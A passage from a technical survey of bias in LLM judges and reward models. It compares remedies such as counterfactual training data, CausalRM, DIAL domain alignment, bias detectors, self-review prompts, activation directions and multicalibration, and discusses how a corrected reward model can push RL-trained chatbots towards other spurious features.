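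| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, feature added | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Generative | Without bias examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Generative | With bias examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model | Hinge, without bias examples | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Reward model | Hinge, with bias examples | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
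| Reward model | Contrastive, without bias examples | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Reward model | Contrastive, with bias examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

For the reward models, changing the data has a much larger effect than changing the objective. Adding the bias examples lowers the rate by 18 to 19 points with either loss, while switching to the contrastive loss lowers it by 2 to 3 points.

The trained judges also do better when a misleading feature is present, by about five points for the generative judge and the contrastive reward model. A judge that ignored the features would score about the same with or without them. The trained judges probably learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, which is overcorrection again. It is less likely that the rewritten pairs are easier, because all 18 existing judges in the study did worse on them than on the originals. Overcorrecting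 for the surface features raises scores on this benchmark because those features are always in the worse answer.

Results on identity cues could show whether a judge has merely learned to penalise "I am a woman", because the training method adds these cues to rejected answers and the benchmark adds them to chosen ones. Such a judge would do worse on the benchmark's identity cues. The overall rates average over all the biases, so they can't show whether this happened.

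Adding bias examples to the training also lowered the generative judge's general accuracy, from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. These results come from training with one bias example for every four ordinary pairs. Using equal numbers of each did not lower the bias sensitivity rate further, but it reduced accuracy on another general benchmark from 60.7% to 53.2%.

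### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leave the data alone and change the reward model. An ordinary reward model computes a vector h that represents the prompt and answer, then turns h into a score. Their model, CausalRM, first converts h into two vectors. Only the first, u, can affect the score. The second, v, is meant to hold everything irrelevant, such as length and style. The training loss is

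L = L_pref + a·K_u + b·L_rec + c·K_v − d·L_adv,

where a, b, c and d are weights. The terms work as follows:

- **L_pref** is the Bradley–Terry loss, with scores computed from u alone.
- **K_u and K_v** penalise u and v for moving away from a standard normal distribution. This limits how much information each can carry, so u has a reason to keep only what helps to predict the label.
- **L_rec** is the error when a decoder reconstructs h from u and v together. It prevents the model from simply discarding information.
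- **L_adv** is the loss of an adversary, a second scorer that tries to predict the label from v. The adversary trains to lower this loss while the rest of the model trains to raise it, which drives information about the label out of v.

This reasoning has a gap, because the loss treats any information that predicts the label as relevant, and that includes spurious features. If lists win 65.5% of the time, the adversary can use them, so training should push information about lists out of v. The model could then keep that information in u, where it affects the score. Only the limit on u counteracts this, and it also favours features that predict the label. As the causal diagram in Liu and colleagues shows, labels alone may not be enough to distinguish quality from something that always accompanies it.

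Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM by planting a spurious feature in the training data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both chosen and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

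InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation but does not split it, lost 4.0 points. This suggests that the limit provides about three quarters of the protection and the split provides the rest. It isn't clear why such a limit would discard a cue that predicts the label so well.

The team also plotted reward against length for the chosen answers to mathematics problems. CausalRM's average reward was almost constant across lengths, while the other reward models tended to score longer answers lower. The chosen answers are natural ones rather than counterfactual pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

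CausalRM's scores also worked better for training other models. On mathematics problems like those in CausalRM's training data, a model trained on its scores reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores and 48.0% for one trained on InfoRM's. InfoRM had resisted one planted phrase, but its scores were evidently still not safe to optimise.

### Other material and other biases

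A method for reducing bias in a new domain has to work on unfamiliar material, and preferably on biases its developers did not anticipate. Developers have tested some methods for this more thoroughly than others.

| Method | Tested on material from outside the training data? | Tested on biases it did not target? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Yes, but all in English and with single questions | No |
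| Polished mistakes (Park and colleagues) | Yes, on several general benchmarks | Partly. The data target errors, and the reward model improved on some of six biases but got worse on others |
| Borrowed answers (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, on general benchmarks | Yes, on a planted phrase, which the new judge favoured less than an ordinary judge did |
| RewardExplainer (He and colleagues) | Yes, on three outside benchmarks | Partly. JudgeBiasBench includes identity cues, but the reported score is an average |
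| Bias-aware training (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes, with different source data and a different rewriting model | No, the same twelve biases appear in training and testing |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Yes, on five mathematics and four dialogue datasets | Yes, on length and a planted phrase, neither of which the method names |

Most of the tests on outside material measure accuracy, which can stay high while a bias persists. CausalRM comes closest to testing whether protection against one bias carries over. Its dialogue reward model was trained on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with the planted phrase added. On four other dialogue datasets, the phrase lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points on average, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary reward model. The protection was uneven, and on answers from Reddit CausalRM's accuracy fell 3.6 points to 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

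On clean data, CausalRM was 2.6 points more accurate than the ordinary model on outside material, in both mathematics and dialogue. The outside mathematics datasets are a weak test of a move to a difficult domain, because they were mostly easier than the training material. The ordinary model scored 83.0% on them, compared with 67.9% on its own test set.

None of these experiments moved a judge into a specialist field such as law or medicine, where the targeted features may be part of a good answer. A judge trained to match the online raters' dislike of jargon might mark down answers for using the precise terms that a doctor needs. This would appear as an improvement on a benchmark where the worse answer always contains the jargon.

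## Adapting a judge to a domain with few or no labels

A developer who moves a judge to a new domain usually has many answers from that domain but few or no labels. The answers show what responses in the domain look like, but not which ones are better. Some methods use this data to retrain the judge, while others correct its verdicts without changing its weights.

### How DIAL aligns two domains

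*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that trains a reward model for a target domain without target labels. It requires labelled preference pairs from the source domain, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and answers from the target domain, such as Korean.

As in any reward model, the base model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector. Two small networks read this vector. The reward head turns it into a score r, and the critic turns it into a number d that should be high for source answers and low for target answers. Training repeats three steps:

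1. Hold the base model fixed and train the critic to widen the gap between its average output on source answers and its average output on target answers.
2. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the base model to shrink that gap, so that the vectors no longer reveal which domain an answer came from.
3. Train the base model and the reward head on the source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The two losses are

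L_domain = mean of d on source answers − mean of d on target answers,

L_source = −mean of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The critic maximises L_domain, while the base model minimises L_source plus a small multiple of L_domain.

A critic could widen the gap without limit by scaling up its outputs, so a penalty discourages d from changing by more than about one unit per unit of distance between vectors. Under that limit, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance W₁, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. If the source answers are at 0 and 1 on a line and the target answers are at 3 and 4, moving each source answer by 3 matches the two sets, so W₁ = 3.

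### What the error bound assumes

Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound on the judge's error in the target domain:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + 2K·L_σ·W₁.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the judge's errors in the source and target domains. The error is the average probability that the judge gives to the worse answer, σ(r(worse) − r(better)). K is the most that the judge's score can change per unit of distance between answers, and L_σ is the steepest slope of σ, which is 1/4. If ε_S is 0.30, K is 1 and W₁ is 0.2, the target error is at most 0.40. In DIAL, the source loss is meant to reduce ε_S and the domain loss is meant to reduce W₁.

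The proof starts from the limit on the judge's slope. If the answers in a pair change slightly, their scores change slightly, so the probability of a wrong verdict can't change much. The proof then averages over the rival answers to give each answer an expected error. Finally, it uses the fact that the average of a function with limited slope can't differ between two domains by more than the slope limit times W₁.

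This argument assumes that the same standard of quality applies in both domains. Suppose the two domains contain identical prompts and answers, but experts in the target domain reverse every preference. Then W₁ is zero, but a judge with an error of 0.1 in the source domain has an error of 0.9 in the target domain. A bound that allowed for two standards would need an extra term for the share of target pairs that the standards rank differently, and that share can't be estimated from unlabelled answers.

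Even when both domains use the same standard, a tiny edit can reverse the true order of a pair. Suppose a long solution to an arithmetic problem is right, a short one contains a wrong digit, and the judge scores the long one 2.2 higher. Its error on this pair is 0.10. In the target domain, a nearly identical pair has the wrong digit in the long solution instead. The scores barely change because the texts are so similar, but the error is now 0.90. The proof doesn't cover this case because it fixes which answer is the winner before comparing the domains.

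The proof also assumes that an answer's expected error is the same function in both domains, although that error depends on the answers it is paired with. W₁ is calculated from individual answers, so it doesn't measure changes in how they are paired. Such changes are likely in practice. For much of the Skywork collection, the answer that ArmoRM scored highest out of five was paired with the one it scored lowest, and such pairs are easier to judge than two answers picked at random. The bound is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

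### DIAL against judges trained on target labels

All four main tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model. The table compares DIAL with a judge trained only on source labels and with one trained on labels from the target domain. The metric is rank correlation with human scores for the essay test and accuracy for the others.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
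| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal → ordinary forum posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled examples → full safety collection | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Essay fragments → full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the language test, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. The data came from three Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and the target texts were machine translations of posts from the same forums. The translations kept the labels from the original votes, so the assumption of a single standard was guaranteed to hold. A Korean legal forum, with different users and different law, would be a harder test.

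For the test on forum posts, a larger Gemma model rewrote the source posts in formal, grammatical English. DIAL closed a little over half the gap to the judge trained on target labels. In the ten-label test, it closed about half the gap. That test involves no change of domain, because the ten labelled examples and the 130,000 unlabelled ones came from the same collection. Accuracy ranged from 0.852 to 0.965, depending on which ten examples had labels.

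The essay test has the largest shift, from fragments of roughly 10 to 100 words to essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL helped least here, closing only about 14% of the gap to what target labels could achieve. A simpler method, which trains the judge to reproduce the preferred source texts as well as score them, reached a rank correlation of 0.562, slightly higher than DIAL's, without any target data.

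Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, where the kind of answers the judge scores changes as the model trains. After each round, they treated the model's latest answers as the target domain and realigned the judge to them. The model learned faster than with a fixed judge when to comply with borderline requests, such as how to kill a Python process, and when to refuse them.

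### A planted shortcut

Another experiment tested DIAL on a known spurious feature. Each question lists five foods and asks which one doesn't belong. In the fruit domain, four items are fruits and the fifth comes from another category, so a judge can answer every question correctly by giving a high score to anything that isn't a fruit. That rule fails on a list of four vegetables and a dessert because none of the five is a fruit.

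Five food categories give 20 combinations of source and target domain. A judge trained only on source labels averaged 31.8% accuracy in the target domain, where guessing would give 20%. DIAL raised the average to 55.9% and improved accuracy in all 20 combinations. With fruits as the source and snacks as the target, for example, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 45.5%.

This is probably because the shortcut reveals which domain a list comes from. In the fruit lists, 20% of items are not fruits, compared with about 95% in the vegetable lists. If the vectors record whether an item is a fruit, the critic can use that information to tell the domains apart, so training discourages recording it. One item in five is the odd one out in both domains, so the vectors can record oddness without helping the critic.

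Wu and Choudhury give an example of how this could fail, in which every source list has four fruits and a vegetable, and every target list has four vegetables and a fruit. The base model could align the vectors for fruits with those for vegetables, and the judge could still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong for the target lists. They suggest using more varied target data to make this shortcut harder to learn.

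### Domain-invariant judges can still be biased

A judge is domain-invariant if its vectors have the same distribution in both domains. An irrelevant attribute can still change such a judge's verdicts.

Suppose half the answers are long in each domain, and source annotators choose the longer answer in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs. Length doesn't help the critic separate the domains, so the alignment does nothing to reduce the judge's use of it. The judge learns a length bonus of 0.64 from the source labels, as in the one-feature model for lists, and applies all of it in the target domain, even if length has nothing to do with quality there. This bias could remain unchanged even if W₁ were exactly zero.

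The language test may contain a real example. Wu and Choudhury's source labels included votes from Reddit's legal advice forum. One of Kumar and colleagues' judges learned from the same source to favour answers beginning "I am a woman". Translation shouldn't change how often people mention their gender, so the alignment shouldn't remove such a preference. Nobody has tested whether DIAL's judges have it.

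Alignment can also remove information that the judge needs. If lists are common in the source domain and rare in the target domain, training against the critic should weaken the judge's use of lists, which helps when layout is irrelevant. But if answer quality differs between the domains, the same training also discourages the judge from using quality. In the mathematics tests by Singh and colleagues, newer models were right far more often than older ones, so correctness helps to distinguish the two sets of answers. Aligning a judge across those two generations would push it somewhat towards ignoring correctness, and only the source labels would counteract this.

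DIAL therefore doesn't replace methods that target a known bias. A developer could apply counterfactual augmentation to the source pairs first and then use DIAL to align the domains, though nobody has tested the combination.

### Pretraining on unlabelled answers

Unlabelled answers can also prepare a judge to learn from a small number of target labels. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative judge in two stages. The model first learns to write two answers to a prompt, without any labels. It then learns to pick the better of two given answers.

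To measure the effect of the domain, the team pretrained judges on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of different kinds, then fine-tuned each judge on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, the target domain.

| Unlabelled pairs used for pretraining | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 74.7% |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| General, without summaries | 67.4% |
| None | 56.5% |

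Pretraining on other domains added 10.9 points, and pretraining on summaries instead added another 7.3. In a separate test, a GRAM judge already trained on general preferences reached 75.6% with only 3,000 labelled summaries, compared with 77.8% for a judge trained on all 92,000.

These results all depend on target labels. Wu and Choudhury tried to do without them by training a reward model on source labels while it also learned to predict target text. In the language test, this was no better than source labels alone and worse with ten labels (0.733 against 0.845), but it helped with essays. One explanation is that pretraining helps a judge represent the target answers, but the judge still needs labels to learn which ones are better.

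GRAM's second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats every label as 90% certain. If d is the difference between the model's raw scores for the preferred answer and the other one, the loss is

−ln σ(d) + 0.1·d.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second penalises confidence. The combined loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.9, or d is about 2.2, so even a feature that always wins gets a limited bonus. For lists that win 65.5% of the time, smoothing lowers the one-feature model's bonus from 0.64 to 0.51, but the judge would still pick the list whenever two answers were otherwise equal.

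The type of judge also affected accuracy outside the source domain. With the same 8-billion-parameter base model and labels, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than an ordinary generative judge on the source collection (69.3% to 66.8%), but the generative judge was more accurate on RewardBench (80.0% to 74.1%). The experiments didn't measure bias, so it isn't known whether the generative judge relied less on spurious features.

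### Mixing target labels with general data

A developer who can get more labels can combine them with general preference data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests this on role-playing chat. Its judge gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the probability that one answer beats another is the probability that it gets the higher rating. Suppose the first answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, and the second is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5. The first answer wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

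The researchers labelled 31,000 role-play examples with both preferences and quality levels. Training pushes the judge's ratings towards 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. The researchers then added an equal amount of general data, which they call unlabelled even though it has preference labels and lacks only the quality levels. Each score below is the average of four measures of how well the judge ranks role-play answers.

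| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Ratings from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ratings and quality levels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

General data helped all three methods, and it helped the one with quality levels most. Some of that gain may come from doubling the amount of training data. The general data came mainly from Skywork and UltraFeedback, so it could also have introduced those collections' biases, which the role-play test doesn't measure.

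### Letting a teacher label the target domain

A developer without annotators can have a teacher model supply preferences for the target domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this on models that write answers, not on judges. They compared five preference-training methods across three shifts: from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence. They created the target preferences by having a larger model answer each target prompt and treating its answer as better than the one in the original dataset.

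This choice of data usually mattered more than the training method. On news summaries, a Llama model trained by DPO on source data beat the human-written reference 58.1% of the time, according to a prompted GPT-5-nano judge. With teacher preferences for the target domain, the rate was 78.5%. Teacher preferences for the source domain raised it to only 62.9%, so most of the gain came from using target material.

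The model also picked up the teacher's phrasing, which the judge's win rates did not show. About 10% of the model's summaries followed a stock pattern that begins "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of human summaries.

Training a judge on the same data would be risky. The teacher's answer wins every pair, so the labels don't distinguish quality from the teacher's style, and the judge could easily acquire teacher preference bias. Karouzos and colleagues trained reward models on such pairs for their reinforcement-learning runs, but their results concern the models that wrote the answers.

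The study also shows that a judge can miss a change of standard between domains. Models trained on engineering questions tended to answer cooking questions like engineers, and the ordinary judge rated those answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise advice in the wrong style, the win rates of models trained only on engineering data fell by 3 to 4 points, while the win rate of the model trained by DPO on the teacher's cooking preferences rose by 3.5 points.

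### A separate bias detector

A developer who can't retrain a judge can have another model check its verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues describe a detector for bias caused by an answer's length, its position, its emotional tone, or a claim that most people prefer it. To train the detector, they gave a judge two versions of the same question, one altered to trigger a bias. To trigger length bias, they cut the correct answer to a mathematics problem down to its final number and left the wrong answer at full length.

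A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right on the normal version and wrong on the altered one. A larger reasoning model explained why each verdict was or wasn't biased, and the researchers kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct conclusion. They fine-tuned detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these explanations. In use, the detector reads the judge's verdict and writes an assessment. If it reports a bias, the judge reads the assessment and decides again. This process can repeat.

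The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight prompted judges on the length test by an average of 37.2 points when the material resembled its training data. The gains were smaller on other material. On factual questions, which its training data on length did not cover, it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter detector raised it to 88.2%. On two outside benchmarks, the smaller detector improved average accuracy under length bias by 1.0 and 2.1 points, compared with 11.1 and 6.8 for the larger one.

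Part of the improvement may come from the detector helping the judge with the question. The detector compares the two answers in its assessment, so it can point out a mistake that the judge would have missed. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's conclusion on whether its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it received the full assessment. If the assessment works partly by solving the problem, the detector also has to be competent in the new domain, and a small detector trained on school mathematics may not help much with law.

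The explanations did prevent one form of overcorrection. Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on the labels alone, and its accuracy fell to zero on a new set where the longer answer was always correct, apparently because it had learned to treat any choice of the longer answer as biased. The detector trained on explanations remained accurate.

### Asking the judge to review itself

Training a detector may be unnecessary when the judge is a capable general model. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides. The other has the judge check its verdict for that bias and then decide again.

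Self-review improved 20 of the 21 model-bias combinations, by up to 15 points. The researchers also tested the 8-billion-parameter detector from Yang and colleagues on three biases absent from its training: fabricated citations, assertive wording and attractive formatting. The detector made the judges worse in five of nine cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though its training had covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

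Self-review was least effective against fabricated citations. Of the 106 such questions that Claude initially got wrong, self-review corrected 28 and the advance warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude noticed that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

A developer may not know which bias to name in the prompt. Claude's accuracy on length bias rose from 94.0% to 94.8% when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", and to 98.6% when it named length. For position bias, the general prompt worked as well as the specific one.

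In the tests of the three new biases, the misleading feature always appeared in the wrong answer, so a judge that learned to penalize every citation would have scored well. Such a judge could mark down good legal answers, which need citations. The tests used factual questions with clear answers, and Yin and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to subjective tasks.

The results may not apply to small fine-tuned judges either. Self-review requires a judge that can follow new instructions, and rewriting the instructions made almost no difference to Auto-J, a fine-tuned judge. A reward model that outputs only a number can't critique its own verdict.

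### Bias directions in a judge's activations

A developer with access to a judge's internal activations can look for signs of bias there. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had general models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues that leave the content unchanged. One cue labels the answer as GPT-2's work, and another reports that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. For each answer, the researchers compared the model's activations with and without the cue:

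Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue).

These differences are concentrated in a few directions for each type of bias. The researchers then trained a linear predictor to estimate whether a negative cue will lower the judge's score by at least one point, based on how far an answer's activations lie along such directions in each layer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor's AUC (the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen affected answer above an unaffected one) was 0.85 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.82 on three unseen benchmarks. Guessing gives 0.5. A more complex predictor with additional features scored 0.93 on the familiar kinds of question but only 0.75 on the unseen benchmarks, probably because it had learned details specific to its training domains. A language model that read only the text scored about 0.63.

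The directions also affect the score. Adding a direction to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with a cue returned the score to near normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues present this as a test of causation, not a remedy.

A remedy would have to allow for differences between domains. Attributing an answer to a disliked group, such as extremists, lowered the score Llama gave it by 0.55 points on school mathematics and by 2.03 on BBQ, a benchmark of socially sensitive questions. A correction tuned on the mathematics questions would probably be too weak on BBQ.

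The unseen benchmarks contained the same types of cue as the training data, so these results show transfer to new subjects but not to new biases. The tests also used general models prompted to act as judges. Nobody has yet shown that the method can find a bias that a fine-tuned judge inherited from its labels.

### Correcting the judge's confidence

If some human labels from the target domain are available, a developer can use them to adjust the judge's probabilities. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with multicalibration, which checks the judge separately within many groups of pairs. One group might contain pairs where the first answer is longer. For each group g and range of confidence I, the method tries to bring the average difference between the human choices and the judge's probabilities close to zero:

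E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1, f(X) in I] ≈ 0.

Y is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, and f(X) is the judge's estimate of the probability that Y is 1. Suppose that in one set of pairs the judge gives the longer answer about a 55% chance of winning, but people choose it only 45% of the time. Lowering the probability to 45% also changes the judge's verdict from the longer answer to the shorter one.

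The developer can name the groups or let the method search for patterns of error in a numerical representation of the text. The guarantee is stronger for named groups, because for unnamed groups it depends on how well the representation captures the judge's errors. In tests on five preference benchmarks, the method reduced miscalibration for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions.

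The number of labels could be a problem in a new domain. With 100 labelled pairs for each combination of length group and confidence range, the human preference rate in each combination has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Three length groups and five confidence ranges make 15 combinations, so that precision would require about 1,500 labels if the pairs were evenly spread.

This method's definition of bias also differs from the counterfactual one, because the method treats the human choices as correct. If the annotators who label the calibration set prefer long answers for no good reason, the corrected judge will too.

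### What each method needs

| Method | From the target domain | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | Unlabelled prompts and answers | Labelled source pairs |
| GRAM | Unlabelled pairs of answers and a few thousand labels | General preference data for the version that needed only 3,000 labels |
| Mixed training | Labelled examples (31,000 in the role-play test) | General preference pairs |
| Teacher preferences | Prompts and existing answers | A stronger model |
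| Separate detector | No labels, but the detector must understand the material | Examples with known answers, altered to trigger each bias |
| Self-review | No labels, but ideally the name of the likely bias | A judge that can follow new instructions |
| Activation directions | No labels in the tests so far | Access to activations, and answers with and without each cue |
| Multicalibration | Human-labelled pairs | The judge's probabilities |

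## Whether a test can show that a bias is gone

As proof that a remedy worked, its developers usually report that the judge's bias fell on an audit set (a fixed collection of examples for measuring that bias) and that its general accuracy held. He et al., for instance, found that their retrained reward models largely kept their accuracy on JudgeBench. Fein et al., who delete the direction that represents a bias inside a reward model, counted accuracy on RewardBench 2 as preserved if a statistical test could rule out a loss of five percentage points.

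Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a remedy can pass both checks and still worsen a chatbot trained on the judge's scores. One way this happens is **reward bias substitution**, in which the remedy weakens one bias and training then pushes the chatbot towards a different spurious feature.

### Why passing is not enough

Spurious features tend to occur together, and many carry some information about quality. Language models often hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so long answers tend to be less confident, and reward models tend to score confident wording higher. Length is also related to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a dispute and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after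 controlling for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore unintentionally favour confident or flattering answers.

The developer also measures the bias and fits the remedy on one set of answers, the audit set. Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot towards answers that the judge scores highly, which may be quite different from those in the audit set. As in the comparison of Gemma and Llama, an answer's probability after training is in theory proportional to p·e^(βr), where p is its probability under the starting model, r is the judge's score and β is the training strength. The result therefore depends on the starting model, but the audit set may not contain any of that model's answers.

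### A zero by construction

To make this precise, Lamparth and colleagues define the judge's **linear reliance** on a set of features. It is the set of weights from a regression of the judge's scores on the features over the audit set:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ R̃],

where Φ is the list of features, R̃ is the judge's score and E is an average over the audit set. To remove feature i, the developer subtracts its share of the score:

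corrected score = R̃ − gᵢφᵢ.

If the developer repeats the regression on the same audit set, the weight on feature i will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged, because the correction subtracts exactly the effect estimated in the first regression. The zero shows that the developer did the subtraction properly, but it doesn't show how the judge will treat other answers.

Take a judge that reacts to length L (+1 for long, −1 for short) and confidence C (+1 for confident, −1 for hedged), with the score

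R̃ = 0.5L + 0.5C + 0.3LC.

Because of the last term, length raises the score more when the answer is confident. If the audit set has equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, the regression gives length a weight of 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.5L.

| Answer | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, confident | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Short, confident | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long, hedged | −0.3 | −0.8 |
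| Short, hedged | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Long and short answers now both average zero, but only because two opposite preferences cancel out. The corrected judge still prefers longer answers when they are confident, and it prefers shorter ones when they are hedged. Confident answers of either length beat hedged ones, so a chatbot trained on these scores will become more confident. Once all its answers are confident, only the preference for longer answers applies, and the judge's reliance on length is back at 0.3.

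If the judge's score is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the reliance can't return like this, because it stays zero on every collection of answers. The chatbot's behaviour can still shift. Suppose the judge adds up length, confidence and true quality with equal weights, and the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) but better (+0.5). Suppose also that the features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and β is 1. Training on the original judge then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and quality by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while training on the corrected judge raises each by 1. Compared with the original judge, the corrected one makes the chatbot more confident and its answers worse, although its reliance on length is zero everywhere.

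### Different outcomes with the same audit scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify a remedy by comparing two chatbots, one trained on the original judge and one on the corrected judge.

| Outcome | Change in true quality | Change in other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Better | None |
| Contaminated success | Better | Some |
| Substitution | Same or worse | Some |
| Overcorrection | Worse | None |
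| No effect | Same | None |

The outcome may also depend on the audit set, in which case fitting the same kind of correction on different examples would move the remedy to a different row.

The main theorem is that no score computed on the audit set can distinguish the first four outcomes. The proof keeps the judge, the correction, the audit set and the definition of quality fixed and varies only the starting model. The table applies this idea to the judge that adds up length, confidence and quality.

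| Length and confidence, correlation | Length and quality, correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance on the audit set are the same in all four rows because they do not depend on the starting model. A benchmark that included the true quality of every audit answer would not distinguish the rows either.

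The theorem assumes that training reaches the theoretical optimum at a fixed strength, and that the features are distinct enough to vary separately. It also requires an audit set that differs from the starting model's own answers. If the two match and the developer knows β, they can estimate the effect of training by reweighting the audit answers by e^(βr), but the estimate will be poor if training favours answers that the starting model almost never writes. The normal distributions and the weighted sum only simplify the calculation.

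This result shows that a remedy that passes its audit can still go wrong, but not how often that happens. Audit scores are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench predicted how well they worked. The rank correlation was 0.75 for picking the best of several answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

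Ranking accuracy also does not detect changes in the size of rewards. If a correction halves every score, the rankings don't change, but the effect on training is the same as halving β. Fein and colleagues point out that RewardBench 2 does not measure reward size, and their own corrections generally narrowed the average gap between chosen and rejected answers.

A companion theorem shows that the answers of the two trained chatbots, together with the audit set, are enough to distinguish the outcomes. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are changes in those answers. In practice, the developer needs a measure of true quality and a list of spurious features to track, and a feature that isn't on the list can change unnoticed.

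### Shorter answers and more overconfidence

To show substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the second Skywork series as the judge. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

R̃ = judge's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each setting. They then gave the models free-form general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check general ability.

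| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With the larger penalty, the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, the rise in confidence and the fall in AUC are all statistically significant. The evidence for the smaller penalty is unclear. Training without a penalty did not cause this damage, so the penalty must be responsible. The penalty would have seemed successful to anyone who checked only length and MMLU.

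It is less certain that a new bias towards confidence was the cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four. The team classifies the result as substitution because confidence did rise, but it did not test whether the judge came to rely more on confidence, or whether the chatbot refused more questions. Another measure, how often the chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user objects, did not change significantly.

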